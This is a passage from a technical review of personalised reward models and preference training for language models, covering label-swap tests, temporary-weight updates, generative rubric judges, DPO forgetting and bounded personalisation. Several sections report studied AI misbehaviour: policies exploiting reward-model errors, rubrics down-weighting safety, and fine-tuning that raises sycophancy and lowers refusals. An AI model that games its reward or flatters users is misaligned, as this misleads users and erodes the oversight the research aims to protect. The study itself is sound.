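In the simplest version, in-context learning, the developer puts a few of the user's preference pairs before the new prompt, labels each response as chosen or rejected, and relies on the model to infer what the user likes.

Language models not trained for this task gain only modestly from seeing a user's past choices. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used Llama models to predict the choices of Chatbot Arena users, half of whom had supplied seven preference pairs or fewer. Adding a selection of past choices to the prompt raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 53.7% to 55.1%, and that of a 70-billion-parameter model from 56.7% to 62.0%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points.

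SynthesizeMe adds a written description of the user to their past choices. The language model generates a possible reason for each past choice, and the method discards any reason that led to a wrong prediction. The model writes the description from the remaining reasons. The method then looks for the past choices that, together with this description, best predict some of the user's other choices. This raised the eight-billion-weight model to 61.6%, but the 70-billion-weight model did no better than with past choices alone.

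Giving general reward models a user's raw history lowered their accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark. In tests of five methods on three subjects, training with user descriptions improved 12 of 15 results for models based on Llama 3.1 8B but only 5 of 15 for those based on Llama 3.2 3B.

### The label-swap test

*Using Context Is Not Enough* directly tests whether a reward model uses the labels in a user's history. The team trained two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with four of a simulated user's past pairs in the prompt. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in some of those pairs, leaving the text unchanged.

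The simulated users follow fixed rules, so the researchers could work out what a changed history implied. In the UF-P-2 dataset, for example, one user always prefers the more helpful answer and the other always prefers the more honest one. The researchers kept a swap only if at least one simulated user fitted the new history and every such user would choose the other answer to the new prompt. A model that used the labels correctly would therefore change its prediction every time.

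On average, only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions changed. The models had used the histories during training, though. On UF-P-2, the Qwen model ranked 48.44% of its training pairs correctly when trained without histories and 97.06% when trained with them. On new pairs, the model trained with histories ranked only 53.33% correctly.

The model most likely used the histories to recognise individual training examples. Its accuracy without histories suggests that the same two answers often appear with opposite labels for the two users, so the answers alone don't determine the right label. A history can distinguish the two cases even if the model ignores who chose what. The researchers drew the four past pairs from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations, so nearly every training example had its own. A model could learn that answer A wins when the history mentions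 visas and chess, and that answer B wins when it mentions taxes and gardening. This would work on the training data but be useless for a new prompt. The researchers also suspect shortcuts of this kind, such as relying on the user's earlier questions.

Telling the model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. On UF-P-2, the instruction raised the share of predictions that changed from 6.83% to 8.98%, and accuracy from 53.33% to 53.97%. On UF-P-4, which adds a user who values truthfulness and one who values following instructions, it lowered the share from 20.82% to 8.17%, and accuracy from 60.46% to 58.80%.

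A model may forget little simply because it barely uses a user's labels to personalise its scores, so a retention test is more informative alongside a label-swap test. But the swap test is hard to apply to real people, because nobody knows for certain what they would prefer if their earlier choices had been reversed.

### Writing choices into temporary weights

The team's alternative, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), uses the labels to change the model's weights temporarily. One step in each layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers, k, by a matrix, W. P-TTT makes a temporary copy of W in every sixth layer.

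For each past pair, the model reads the chosen and rejected responses separately. P-TTT takes the list k at the last token of each response, which gives k+ for the chosen one and k− for the rejected one. It then updates the temporary matrix:

W ← W + ηv(k+ − k−)ᵀ

Here η is the step size, set to 0.5, and v is a direction derived from the weights of the scoring head. Moving the layer's output along v is meant to raise the reward. When the model scores a new answer, it uses the temporary matrix at the last token, where the scoring head reads the result, and the original matrix at all other tokens.

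The update raises the score of new answers that resemble the chosen responses more than the rejected ones. Suppose k has two entries, with k+ = (1, 3) and k− = (2, 1), so the difference is (−1, 2). Answer A has k = (2, 0) and answer B has k = (1, 2). Multiplying each answer's entries by the matching entries of the difference and adding the results gives −2 for A and 3 for B. If moving the output by one unit along v adds 1 to the reward, a step size of 0.5 lowers A's score by 1 and raises B's by 1.5. With original scores of 3 for A and 1.5 for B, the new scores are 2 and 3, so B now ranks first.

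Swapping the labels reverses the difference to (1, −2), which gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 0. The researchers prove that in a simplified one-layer model, swapping all the labels always reverses the update's effect on the gap between two answers' scores. The ranking changes only if that effect is larger than the original gap. In the label-swap test, 77.81% of P-TTT's initially correct predictions changed.

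The update takes little compute because a simple formula gives the new matrix, without the backward pass that ordinary training requires. Every past pair moves the output along the same v, so the total change to each matrix has rank 1, however many choices the user has made, whereas the low-rank adaptation in the drawer experiment had rank 16. But a low rank does not limit the size of the change, and a strong update can still reverse a general judgement.

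### Accuracy, speed and the missing general test

The table shows percentage accuracy on new pairs for the Qwen model. In this version of PersonalLLM, each simulated user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model without user information | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
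| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |
| P-TTT, updating and applying the weights at every token | 59.5 | 50.2 | 53.7 |
| P-TTT, updating the weights for next-word prediction | 50.1 | 58.2 | 50.0 |

With the Llama model, P-TTT reached 74.5%, 64.6% and 62.5% on the three datasets. Across both models and all three datasets, it beat the best alternative by 2.3 to 5.9 points. That alternative was usually Meta Reward Modeling, Cai and colleagues' method, which adjusts a few personal weights.

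The last two rows of the table show that both main parts of the design matter. Temporary weights did not help when their update was designed to predict text rather than rank responses. Updating them at every token removed most or all of the benefit, probably because a preference label applies to a whole response.

Once P-TTT has processed the history, the past pairs can be left out of the prompt, because keeping them changed accuracy by less than half a point. Leaving them out makes scoring 1.7 to 1.8 times faster than putting the history in the prompt, and 6 to 10 times faster than fine-tuning the whole model on the same choices for three steps. P-TTT took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds to score a batch of 32 samples.

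These results come from small models and simulated users who never contradict themselves. The UF-P tests use new prompts, but their users follow the same rules as the users in the training data. Half the PersonalLLM test samples came from users who were not in the training data, but the paper reports only the combined accuracy for new and familiar users.

The researchers did not test general preference ability, and their three datasets are a poor substitute for doing so. A shared model without user information was right only about half the time on UF-P-2 and PersonalLLM, so users in those datasets share almost no preferences that general judgement could predict. A model could lose its ability to recognise dangerous advice without becoming less accurate on either dataset.

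Developers can discard the temporary weights after each user, but the training that makes P-TTT work permanently changes the shared model. The team started with an instruction-tuned language model, without first training it as a general reward model, and fine-tuned every weight for three passes over the personal data. The pooled models of Dong and colleagues lost up to 22 points in safety after training on conflicting choices. P-TTT may cause less damage because the user's history helps explain the conflicting choices, but this remains untested.

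### A judge that compares writing styles

A reward model can also write out its reasons before giving a score. This kind, called a generative reward model, produces its judgement as text and does not need a scoring head. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, trained one to judge which of two responses better matches a person's writing style. It reads a sample of the person's writing instead of their past choices, lists criteria, compares the responses and gives each a score.

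The team built preference pairs from news articles, emails and essays by known authors. The better response in a pair was another text by the same author or a text with five or six words replaced by synonyms. The worse response was a text by someone else, a random continuation or a language model's attempt to imitate the author. The imitations made the task harder because they copied obvious features of the author's style.

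In the first stage of training, the model learned from explanations written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. The team removed any explanation that gave the worse response the higher score, which left about 17,200 examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generated its own explanations. It received a reward of 1 for ranking the two responses correctly, 0 for ranking them incorrectly and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

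The table shows percentage accuracy for the version with seven billion weights. None of the authors in these tests appeared in the training data. The last column covers types of writing that were also absent from the training data, such as blogs and chat logs.

| Training | News articles | Mixed writing | New types of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Explanations only | 86.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 |
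| Reinforcement learning only | 83.7 | 84.2 | 80.2 |
| Both stages | 93.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 |

Three ordinary reward models scored between 63% and 69% on these tests, but they did not receive the writing sample, so they had no information about the author's style. Llama 3.1 70B, which did receive it, scored about 94% without special training. The two training stages therefore brought a small model close to what a much larger one could already do. Giving the trained model three writing samples instead of one added only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

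After reinforcement learning, the model sometimes used criteria that were missing from the example explanations. One author had written an essay on gender discrimination that drew on working as a male secretary, and for this author the model favoured a response that also argued from a personal story. The explanations make such judgements easier for people to check. But the main test covers only five authors, and the test on new types of writing only three, so the 90% accuracy may not hold for a wider population.

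The labels measure stylistic similarity, which may differ from what a person wants to read. Someone who writes long, rambling emails may prefer short, clear answers. Neither the labels nor the four criteria suggested in the instructions for writing explanations (style, tone, fluency and relevance to the person) account for correctness, so a false answer could beat a true one by matching the person's voice better. Li and colleagues did not test the model's general judgement. A developer could use the model alongside an unchanged general reward model, but would still have to decide how much weight to give each score.

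### A new rubric for each question

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generative reward model. For each new question, the model reads three of the user's past preference pairs and describes what the user seems to want in that situation. It then writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and uses it to score the candidate answers. Like the sparse mixture in the previous section, it can give the same person different weights for different questions, but its criteria are written in words and are not limited to a fixed set.

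The model went through three training stages:

- **Learning from examples.** OpenAI's o3 model wrote descriptions, rubrics and scores from users' past choices and stated preferences. P-GenRM learned to produce similar evaluations from a filtered set of these.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model had to infer preferences from past choices alone. It received 1 point for scoring the chosen response higher and up to 0.5 points if another language model found that its evaluation covered the user's stated preferences. Where a user had stated none, the team generated them from the history.
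- **Harder pairs.** The team gradually increased the share of difficult comparisons and rewarded only correct rankings.

The table shows how accurately each model predicts the choices of real Chatbot Arena and PRISM users. All the models have eight billion weights except o3, whose size OpenAI has not published.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data | 67.2 | 63.3 |
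| The same with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| o3 with P-GenRM's instructions | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| P-GenRM after learning from examples | 66.8 | 57.1 |
| P-GenRM after reinforcement learning | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| P-GenRM after all three stages | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Final model, combining 24 evaluations | 75.9 | 68.1 |

The ordinary reward model had no information about individual users, so most of the preferences P-GenRM predicts are probably shared by the people in these datasets. The standard errors are also fairly large, at nearly 2 points on Chatbot Arena and between 0.5 and 0.9 on PRISM.

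Three past choices seem to be enough for this method. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 59.8% with one preference pair to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, then stayed about the same with four (72.5%). Accuracy also did not depend much on how common a user's preferences were. Zhang and colleagues grouped PRISM users with similar preferences and found that average accuracy was almost the same whether they counted every choice equally or every group equally. Accuracy for individual groups ranged from 58% to 75%.

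The last row of the table comes from repeating the evaluation. P-GenRM generates 16 evaluations from the user's own history and eight from the histories of similar users. It averages each set and adds the two averages, so other people's preferences contribute as much to the final score as the user's own. The benefit of including other people's preferences is doubtful, because 32 evaluations from the user's own history did almost as well, at 75.6% and 67.7%. Using 16 similar users instead of eight lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%, slightly worse than a single evaluation. The additional users may have had less in common with the original user.

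Combining 24 evaluations increased the time for the whole Chatbot Arena test from about 14 to 23 minutes on eight processors. An ordinary reward model with a scoring head is normally faster because it doesn't write an explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on personal questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset it was not trained on. Given three past interactions per user, P-GenRM ranked six language models by how well they answered. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 with rankings based on the users' actual requirements, compared with 0.62 for a general model with 235 billion weights. This difference is too small to show that P-GenRM is better, because with only six models to rank, the smallest possible change in the correlation on any one subject is about 0.06.

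### How a rubric can neglect safety

Two rubrics for the same PRISM user show how a written rubric can neglect general preferences. One, for a request for music recommendations, weighted helpfulness at 30, factual accuracy at 20 and safety at 5, and divided the remaining 45 among qualities such as clarity and creativity. The other, for a question about moral responsibility, also weighted safety at 5, with the explanation that the user had not raised any safety concerns.

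A low safety weight does little harm when someone wants music recommendations, but the reasoning behind it could be dangerous elsewhere, because people rarely mention safety when every answer they have seen was safe. Suppose each criterion is marked out of 10 and the overall score is the weighted average. If safety has a weight of 5 out of 100, an answer that gets 0 for safety instead of 10 loses only 0.5 points. Two extra marks for helpfulness, with a weight of 30, would more than offset that by adding 0.6 points. A developer can see this problem in a written rubric and set a minimum weight, which is much harder with an unnamed learned function.

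P-GenRM's results come from PersonalRewardBench, which would be unlikely to reveal such a failure. Ryan and colleagues built this benchmark from Chatbot Arena and PRISM (it is separate from Ma's similarly named benchmark). They kept only users with at least five preference pairs, questions that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. This filtering makes the benchmark a better test of individual taste, but it removes many of the comparisons that nearly everyone would judge the same way.

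Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM to train a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters. Three language-model judges rated how well its answers suited each user, and its average score rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. A 70-billion-parameter Llama without this training scored 3.16. The researchers did not report separate safety or reasoning scores for the policy or for P-GenRM.

### Separating the effect of training from the effect of the history

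Using o3 with instructions avoids one source of forgetting because its weights never change. Removing the user's history restores its original behaviour. P-GenRM was 3.5 points more accurate than o3 on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points more accurate on PRISM, but training permanently changed its shared weights. P-TTT and PersRM-R1 involve the same compromise.

A user's history can distort the scores of an otherwise sound model when the model reads it, in addition to any damage done by this training. To separate the two effects, developers could use the same general preference pairs to test the original model, the trained model without a history, and the trained model with histories from several users. A drop in accuracy from the original model to the trained model without a history would show damage from the shared training, and any further change would come from the histories. For P-TTT, the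 version without a history would use the original matrices. P-GenRM and PersRM-R1 would need a neutral history or writing sample, because their training always included information about a person.

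## When personal preferences train the language model directly

The methods in the previous sections personalise the model that scores answers. The language model itself can also lose general ability when it learns one person's preferences. The risk is most direct under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

### Different preferences damage different abilities

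In *BAPO*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues personalised Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights that Microsoft had already trained with DPO on general preferences and safety. They used DPO to make ten versions, one for each of the six styles in P-Soups and the four main roles in the Domain-Specific Preference data. They trained each version in a single pass over at least 45,000 preference pairs, using low-rank adaptation at rank 32.

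The damage depended on which preference the model was trained on. The literature preference clearly lowered accuracy on Science QA, a set of science questions, while the academic preference lowered it less. The concise style hurt performance on the humanities questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, much more than the friendly style did. But the friendly style lowered the honesty score on HHH-Alignment, and the academic preference raised it.

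Across the six styles, the models averaged 65.7% on MMLU's social science questions, compared with 62.7% for the original model. The standard deviation was 8.4 points, which is large enough that at least one of the six must have scored below the original.

One of the paper's examples shows that training a model on a preferred style can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Asked how much water to add to a melon to make a watermelon, the original model answers that this is impossible because they are different fruits. The version trained with DPO on the literature preference replies in verse and recommends a cup of water for every pound of melon.

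Training a model on a particular style can also suppress useful content that the model could still produce. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model on 519 answers rewritten in a brief, plain style. The typical answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152, and the share of expected risk warnings in investment answers fell by about 22 percentage points. When Han made the original model write equally short answers, most of the difference in warnings disappeared. The result is tentative because Han could not confirm afterwards which model had produced each set of investment answers. Brevity can't explain the lower humanities scores in the Phi-3 experiment, though, since MMLU only requires the model to choose an option.

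### Why DPO overlooks the original answer

The DPO loss compares the policy with a frozen reference model, but only on the chosen and rejected responses:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [change in log π(y+ | x) − change in log π(y− | x)])

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to a response, and each change is measured from the reference model. If β is 0.1, and the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 2 while that of the rejected response falls by 18, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. The formula does not include the base response, which is the answer the original model would have given to the same prompt, so the probability of that response can collapse without changing the loss.

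Lee and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the chosen, rejected and base responses during training. The chosen response quickly became more likely and then levelled off, while the other two became much less likely. The base response's probability fell further with the P-Soups styles than with the reader roles. They suspect this is because the responses in a P-Soups pair cover the same content and differ only in superficial style.

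### Anchoring the base response

Their remedy, base-anchored preference optimisation (BAPO), adds a penalty when the base response, y_b, becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

anchor = max(0, log π_ref(y_b | x) − log π_θ(y_b | x))

total loss = DPO loss + 5 × anchor

π_ref is the reference model and π_θ is the policy in training. If the log-probability of the base response falls from −40 to −40.5, the response is 39% less likely than before. The anchor is 0.5 and adds 2.5 to the loss, far more than the DPO loss of 0.69 for a pair the model has not yet learned. If the log-probability rises to −39.8, the anchor is 0, so the policy can become more confident in its original answer without a penalty. Developers can generate the base responses once, before training, and store them.

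The table compares the methods on the P-Soups styles. The figures are percentage accuracy, averaged over the six styles.

| Method | Science QA | MMLU humanities | Honesty | User's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.8 | 55.4 | 80.3 | – |
| DPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 76.0 | 93.2 |
| RSO | 80.8 | 55.3 | 78.4 | 93.0 |
| DPOP | 80.6 | 54.7 | 79.2 | 92.2 |
| ORPO | 68.5 | 50.5 | 74.9 | 84.6 |
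| IPO | 52.2 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 89.6 |
| BAPO | 81.0 | 55.1 | 80.6 | 97.8 |

BAPO stayed close to the original model on the general tests. Its results also varied less between styles, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points for honesty compared with 4.8 for DPO. It was also the best at ranking the user's own pairs. On the reader roles, it ranked 97.0% of them correctly, compared with 87.1% for DPO. The anchor therefore seems to help the model learn the user's preference as well as retain its general preference ability.

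DPOP is the most informative comparison with BAPO because it uses a similar penalty but applies it to the chosen response. It kept more general ability than DPO but less than BAPO, which suggests that it matters which response the penalty protects. ORPO has no reference model, and its knowledge scores fell much further. The collapse under IPO, another variant of DPO, may reflect unsuitable training settings rather than a flaw in the method.

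Several details weaken the case for BAPO. The honesty part of HHH-Alignment has only about 60 pairs, so the average drop of 4.3 points under DPO amounts to fewer than three pairs. In the results for the reader roles, IPO and DPOP have identical scores on all three parts of that test, which is probably a copying error. With Gemma 2B, a smaller model, BAPO hardly differed from DPO. After training on P-Soups, BAPO scored 64.2% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 63.9% for DPO and 67.4% for the original model.

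The tests also had models choose between given answers, and a model can do this well even as its own writing gets worse. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that fine-tuning mostly damaged performance on tasks that required generating text, such as coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, while multiple-choice scores were comparatively stable. *CapTrack* (2026) reports a similar split for DPO, which largely preserved factual knowledge but reduced refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1% in Llama models and 1.1% in Qwen models.

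A theoretical argument in *BAPO* assumes that general and personal preferences depend on separate features of a response. If the features behind general preferences are already known, the model has fewer to learn from the user's choices. The assumption fits a user who wants the same facts in a different voice, but not one who would accept a less accurate answer for a better joke, because accuracy then matters to both preferences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related conflict, in which a user wants humorous but possibly harmful answers and the anchor keeps the model's answers harmless. The anchor also preserves any bias in the original model.

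### Drift from the starting model

The falling probability of the base response is one example of a broader pattern. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that they could predict how much a policy would forget from how far its answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They needed no data from the old tasks to do this.

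The first test used a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The network then learned to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while changes in its hidden states, which methods such as ANCHOR penalise, explained only 52% to 55%. In language models with three billion weights, a similar curve explained 71%.

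The same experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same level of success on the new task, even without a Kullback–Leibler penalty. This appears to be because it is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written.

An invented example shows why this helps. A model shown an image of a 4 answers "4" 50% of the time, "9" 40% and "0" 10%. Reinforcement learning that rewards any even digit can remove the "9" and keep the other two in proportion, which gives 83% for "4" and 17% for "0". The divergence from the original model is 0.51. Supervised examples that label every even digit "0" train the model to give an answer it rarely gave before, and the divergence is 2.30. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the original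 model's answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

DPO normally learns from fixed responses that the policy did not write. *RL's Razor* tested SimPO, a close relative that also learns from pairs of fixed responses, but not DPO itself. SimPO caused forgetting similar to that of supervised fine-tuning, so learning from rejected answers was not enough to protect the model.

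These findings also help explain BAPO. The divergence that best predicted forgetting is the average of log π_ref(y | x) − log π_θ(y | x) over answers sampled from the original model. BAPO's anchor calculates the same difference for one such answer and replaces negative values with 0. The anchor is therefore a rough, one-sample version of the divergence. The DPO loss, by contrast, uses responses that the original model might never have generated.

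### Reinforcement learning also forgets

Later studies support part of this account but disagree about how far it extends. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Removing the Kullback–Leibler penalty made little difference in most of their tests, which again suggests that on-policy data is what reduces forgetting. Training on examples written only by the initial model did not protect as well, but training on examples that the current model rewrote at the start of each pass greatly reduced forgetting. For personalisation, this suggests asking users to compare fresh answers from the current model instead of repeatedly training on an old set.

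Divergence on the new task doesn't always predict forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset, but often a negative one on a biomedical dataset. Each correlation was based on only six results, so neither finding is firm.

The strongest counterexample comes from models that process both images and text. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion weights on five tasks in sequence, including navigation and medical questions. Its average score on 11 outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 44.9% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 53.1% and 50.9% after two common forms of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the loss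 was still substantial.

Luo and colleagues argue that the usual penalty measures drift in the wrong place. It compares the new and old models on prompts from the current task, but forgetting depends on how behaviour changes on earlier tasks. They proved a limit on the loss:

fall in average reward on the old task ≤ B √(H × D / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. If B is 1 and H is 100, a D of 0.0002 guarantees that the average reward falls by no more than 0.1. A small divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar.

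This matters for BAPO because BAPO places its anchors only on the prompts in the personal data. In the Phi-3 experiment, those prompts covered many subjects, but a real user's prompts might cover only a few.

Luo and colleagues' own method, continual policy optimisation, penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It needs no old data, and the model trained with it averaged 64.3% on the outside benchmarks, higher than the original model. But the method protects no weights during the first task, because there are no earlier changes to measure, so a developer personalising a model for the first time would need a record of how its weights changed during general training.

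Forgetting also depends on other features of the training. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models forgot little when developers combined on-policy reinforcement learning, a large pretrained model and low-rank adaptation. Removing any one of the three caused severe forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues showed that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can also preserve much more of a model's earlier abilities than previous comparisons suggested. On a task of choosing software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced accuracy by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of those abilities. On science questions, choosing settings only for the new task raised its score by 2.2 points but reduced general ability by an extra 7.1 points. Even with better settings, the best supervised model on US bar exam questions lost 9.9 points elsewhere.

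The team found no warning sign in the training loss or the size of the weight changes, so developers have to test general abilities directly. Three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts) led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine. Joshi and colleagues say researchers should try the same approach in DPO and reward-model training. The Phi-3 experiments used a conventional learning rate, and a lower one might have reduced DPO's disadvantage.

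### Choosing which comparisons to train on

Another way to limit forgetting is to leave out the preference pairs most likely to cause it. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) introduces BALIGN, which scores each pair for three risks before DPO begins.

The first is the reference margin, which is the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, both under the original model. If the margin is large and positive, the model already favours the chosen response and has little to learn from the pair. If it is large and negative, the model must change a lot to learn the pair. For one Llama model, the method treats positive margins as three times as risky as negative ones of the same size, so a margin of 0.4 gets a score of 0.3 and a margin of −0.4 gets 0.1.

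The second risk is a large difference in length, which can dominate the training signal. The third is vocabulary similar to that of general tests. Training on such text may interfere with existing abilities or teach the preference less effectively.

To test each measure, the team used it to divide a set of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs into five equal groups by risk, then trained a separate model on each group. When they ranked the pairs by reference margin, training on the lowest-risk group lowered general ability by 0.08 points, and training on the highest-risk group lowered it by 3.48. Models trained on the riskiest pairs also learned the preference less well. Vocabulary similarity predicted how well a model learned the preference but not how much general ability it lost.

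The next table shows changes in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B trained on harmlessness preferences.

| Training data | Loss of general ability | Gain in preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| 5% selected by BALIGN | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Nearly all the improvement in retention came from using less data, since a random 5% did almost as well. Careful selection mainly helped the model learn the preference.

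Kim and colleagues did not test this method on individual users, and it could cause problems for them. Five per cent of 200 choices is only ten pairs. Filtering out large negative margins could also remove the choices that best show how a person differs from the original model.

A user's feedback may be too limited to cause much forgetting. *COPE* (2026) personalised a model with 1.7 billion weights over 51 interactions. The model's MMLU score went from 60.12% to 59.93%, and its scores for mathematics and following instructions also stayed within the margin of error. These tests did not cover safety.

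### Why the reward and the policy both need protection

A penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point can limit the harm from a bad reward model, but it can't correct the reward. After one training step, for example, the three-weight reward model from the drawer-closing section scored the funnier answer in the user's pair 2.40 higher than the other answer, and the less accurate answer in a general pair 0.64 higher than the more accurate one. The table shows how often the optimal policy would give each of these answers at three values of β, the strength of the penalty, if it started out equally likely to give either answer in a pair.

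| β | User's funnier answer | Less accurate answer in the general pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 92% | 65% |
| 10 | 56% | 52% |

No value of β makes the more accurate answer the more likely one. A strong penalty removes almost all of the error but also most of the personalisation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about reward models in general and recommends improving the reward itself.

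A reward model can be unreliable even near the original policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that policies trained with a Kullback–Leibler penalty began to exploit errors in the reward at fairly small distances from the original policy. A method that estimated where the reward model had enough data to be accurate let the policy move further without this problem. A personalised reward model may be reliable in even fewer cases, because one person's choices cover so few kinds of prompt.

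An accurate reward doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep its general abilities either. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the reward was based mainly on whether answers were correct, yet the policies lost ability on other benchmarks. The reward was accurate for the training prompts, but it did not measure whether the policy preserved its behaviour on other prompts. Similarly, the versions of Phi-3 trained with DPO on P-Soups learned to rank their users' pairs well but became less honest on average.

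Best-of-n selection avoids this second kind of damage because it leaves the policy unchanged, but a damaged reward model can still pick a bad answer over a good one.

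## Which shared judgements a personal reward may override

A personalised reward model should sometimes disagree with the majority, but preventing it from forgetting general preferences doesn't determine when it should. A model that has kept all its general ability can still learn, correctly, that its user prefers flattery to criticism or a dangerous answer to a refusal. Several researchers therefore propose bounded personalisation, in which users can change some of the model's judgements while others stay fixed for everyone.

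### The case for learning individual preferences

Gârbacea argues that language models should learn individual preferences, within such bounds, instead of averaged ones. The argument rests partly on Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about voting. Under the theorem, no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a few reasonable conditions at once, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person decide everything. Gârbacea accepts that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models, which use continuous scores, but concludes that every way of averaging favours some people's values over others'.

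The losses also add up. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them badly in all three. If 60% of people share the majority taste in each, and the three tastes are independent, only 22% have the majority taste in all three.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much real people gain from individual fitting. The team invited 530 participants in the PRISM dataset back after two years to talk to four Llama models without knowing which was which. They had fine-tuned one model with DPO on the participants' pooled choices. Another also learned a code for each participant, using a DPO version of Li, Lipton and Liu's personalised loss.

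| Model | Favourite after the first response | Rating out of 100, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuned with a code for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on a diverse group's pooled choices, and fitting to individuals added only 1.5 points. This weakens the case for personalisation, though people with unusual tastes may gain more than the average.

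Gârbacea makes a similar point in reply to the objection that averaged models are good enough. Satisfied users may not know what they are missing, and high average satisfaction can hide users the model serves badly. The first argument is weaker against *PRISM-X*, because its participants compared the models side by side.

Another objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn from. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as those about communication style, are fairly stable, while others reasonably change with the situation. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that their own description of their preferences, written two years earlier, still applied, although nearly half changed it when given the chance.

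### Style for the user, accuracy for everyone

Gârbacea sets the limits of personalisation according to who bears the consequences. Users may freely change what mainly affects themselves, such as tone, length and level of expertise. The same standards must apply to everyone for factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms other people. Sensitive or value-laden topics fall between these two groups, and personalising them requires safeguards such as being open about what the model has learned and letting the user correct it.

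Some critics worry that nobody could audit or regulate billions of models that each behave differently. Gârbacea answers that developers can vary style while holding every model to the same standards of accuracy and safety.

However, the principle doesn't fully explain the list. Accuracy stays fixed, even though a false answer that one person reads for amusement may affect nobody else. Flattery is partly a matter of tone, but a model that praises a bad business plan also misleads its user.

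People also reward flattery. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning raised sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) by 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and relationship-seeking, in which the model acts like a friend, by 0.63. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after a correction for length. These figures combine the pooled and personalised models, so they don't show that individual fitting makes the problem worse. But a personal reward trained on such ratings could learn flattery as one of the user's tastes.

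Gârbacea suggests also learning people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy agreement in the moment but not want a model that always agrees. A developer could then maximise the user's satisfaction while requiring a minimum diversity of views.

### Bounds set by law, companies and users

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, treat many benefits and risks of personalisation as closely linked. A more useful model may make people depend on it, and a more empathetic one may lead them to reveal too much. A model that respects a person's values may also reinforce their biases, which may make society more polarised if it happens to many people.

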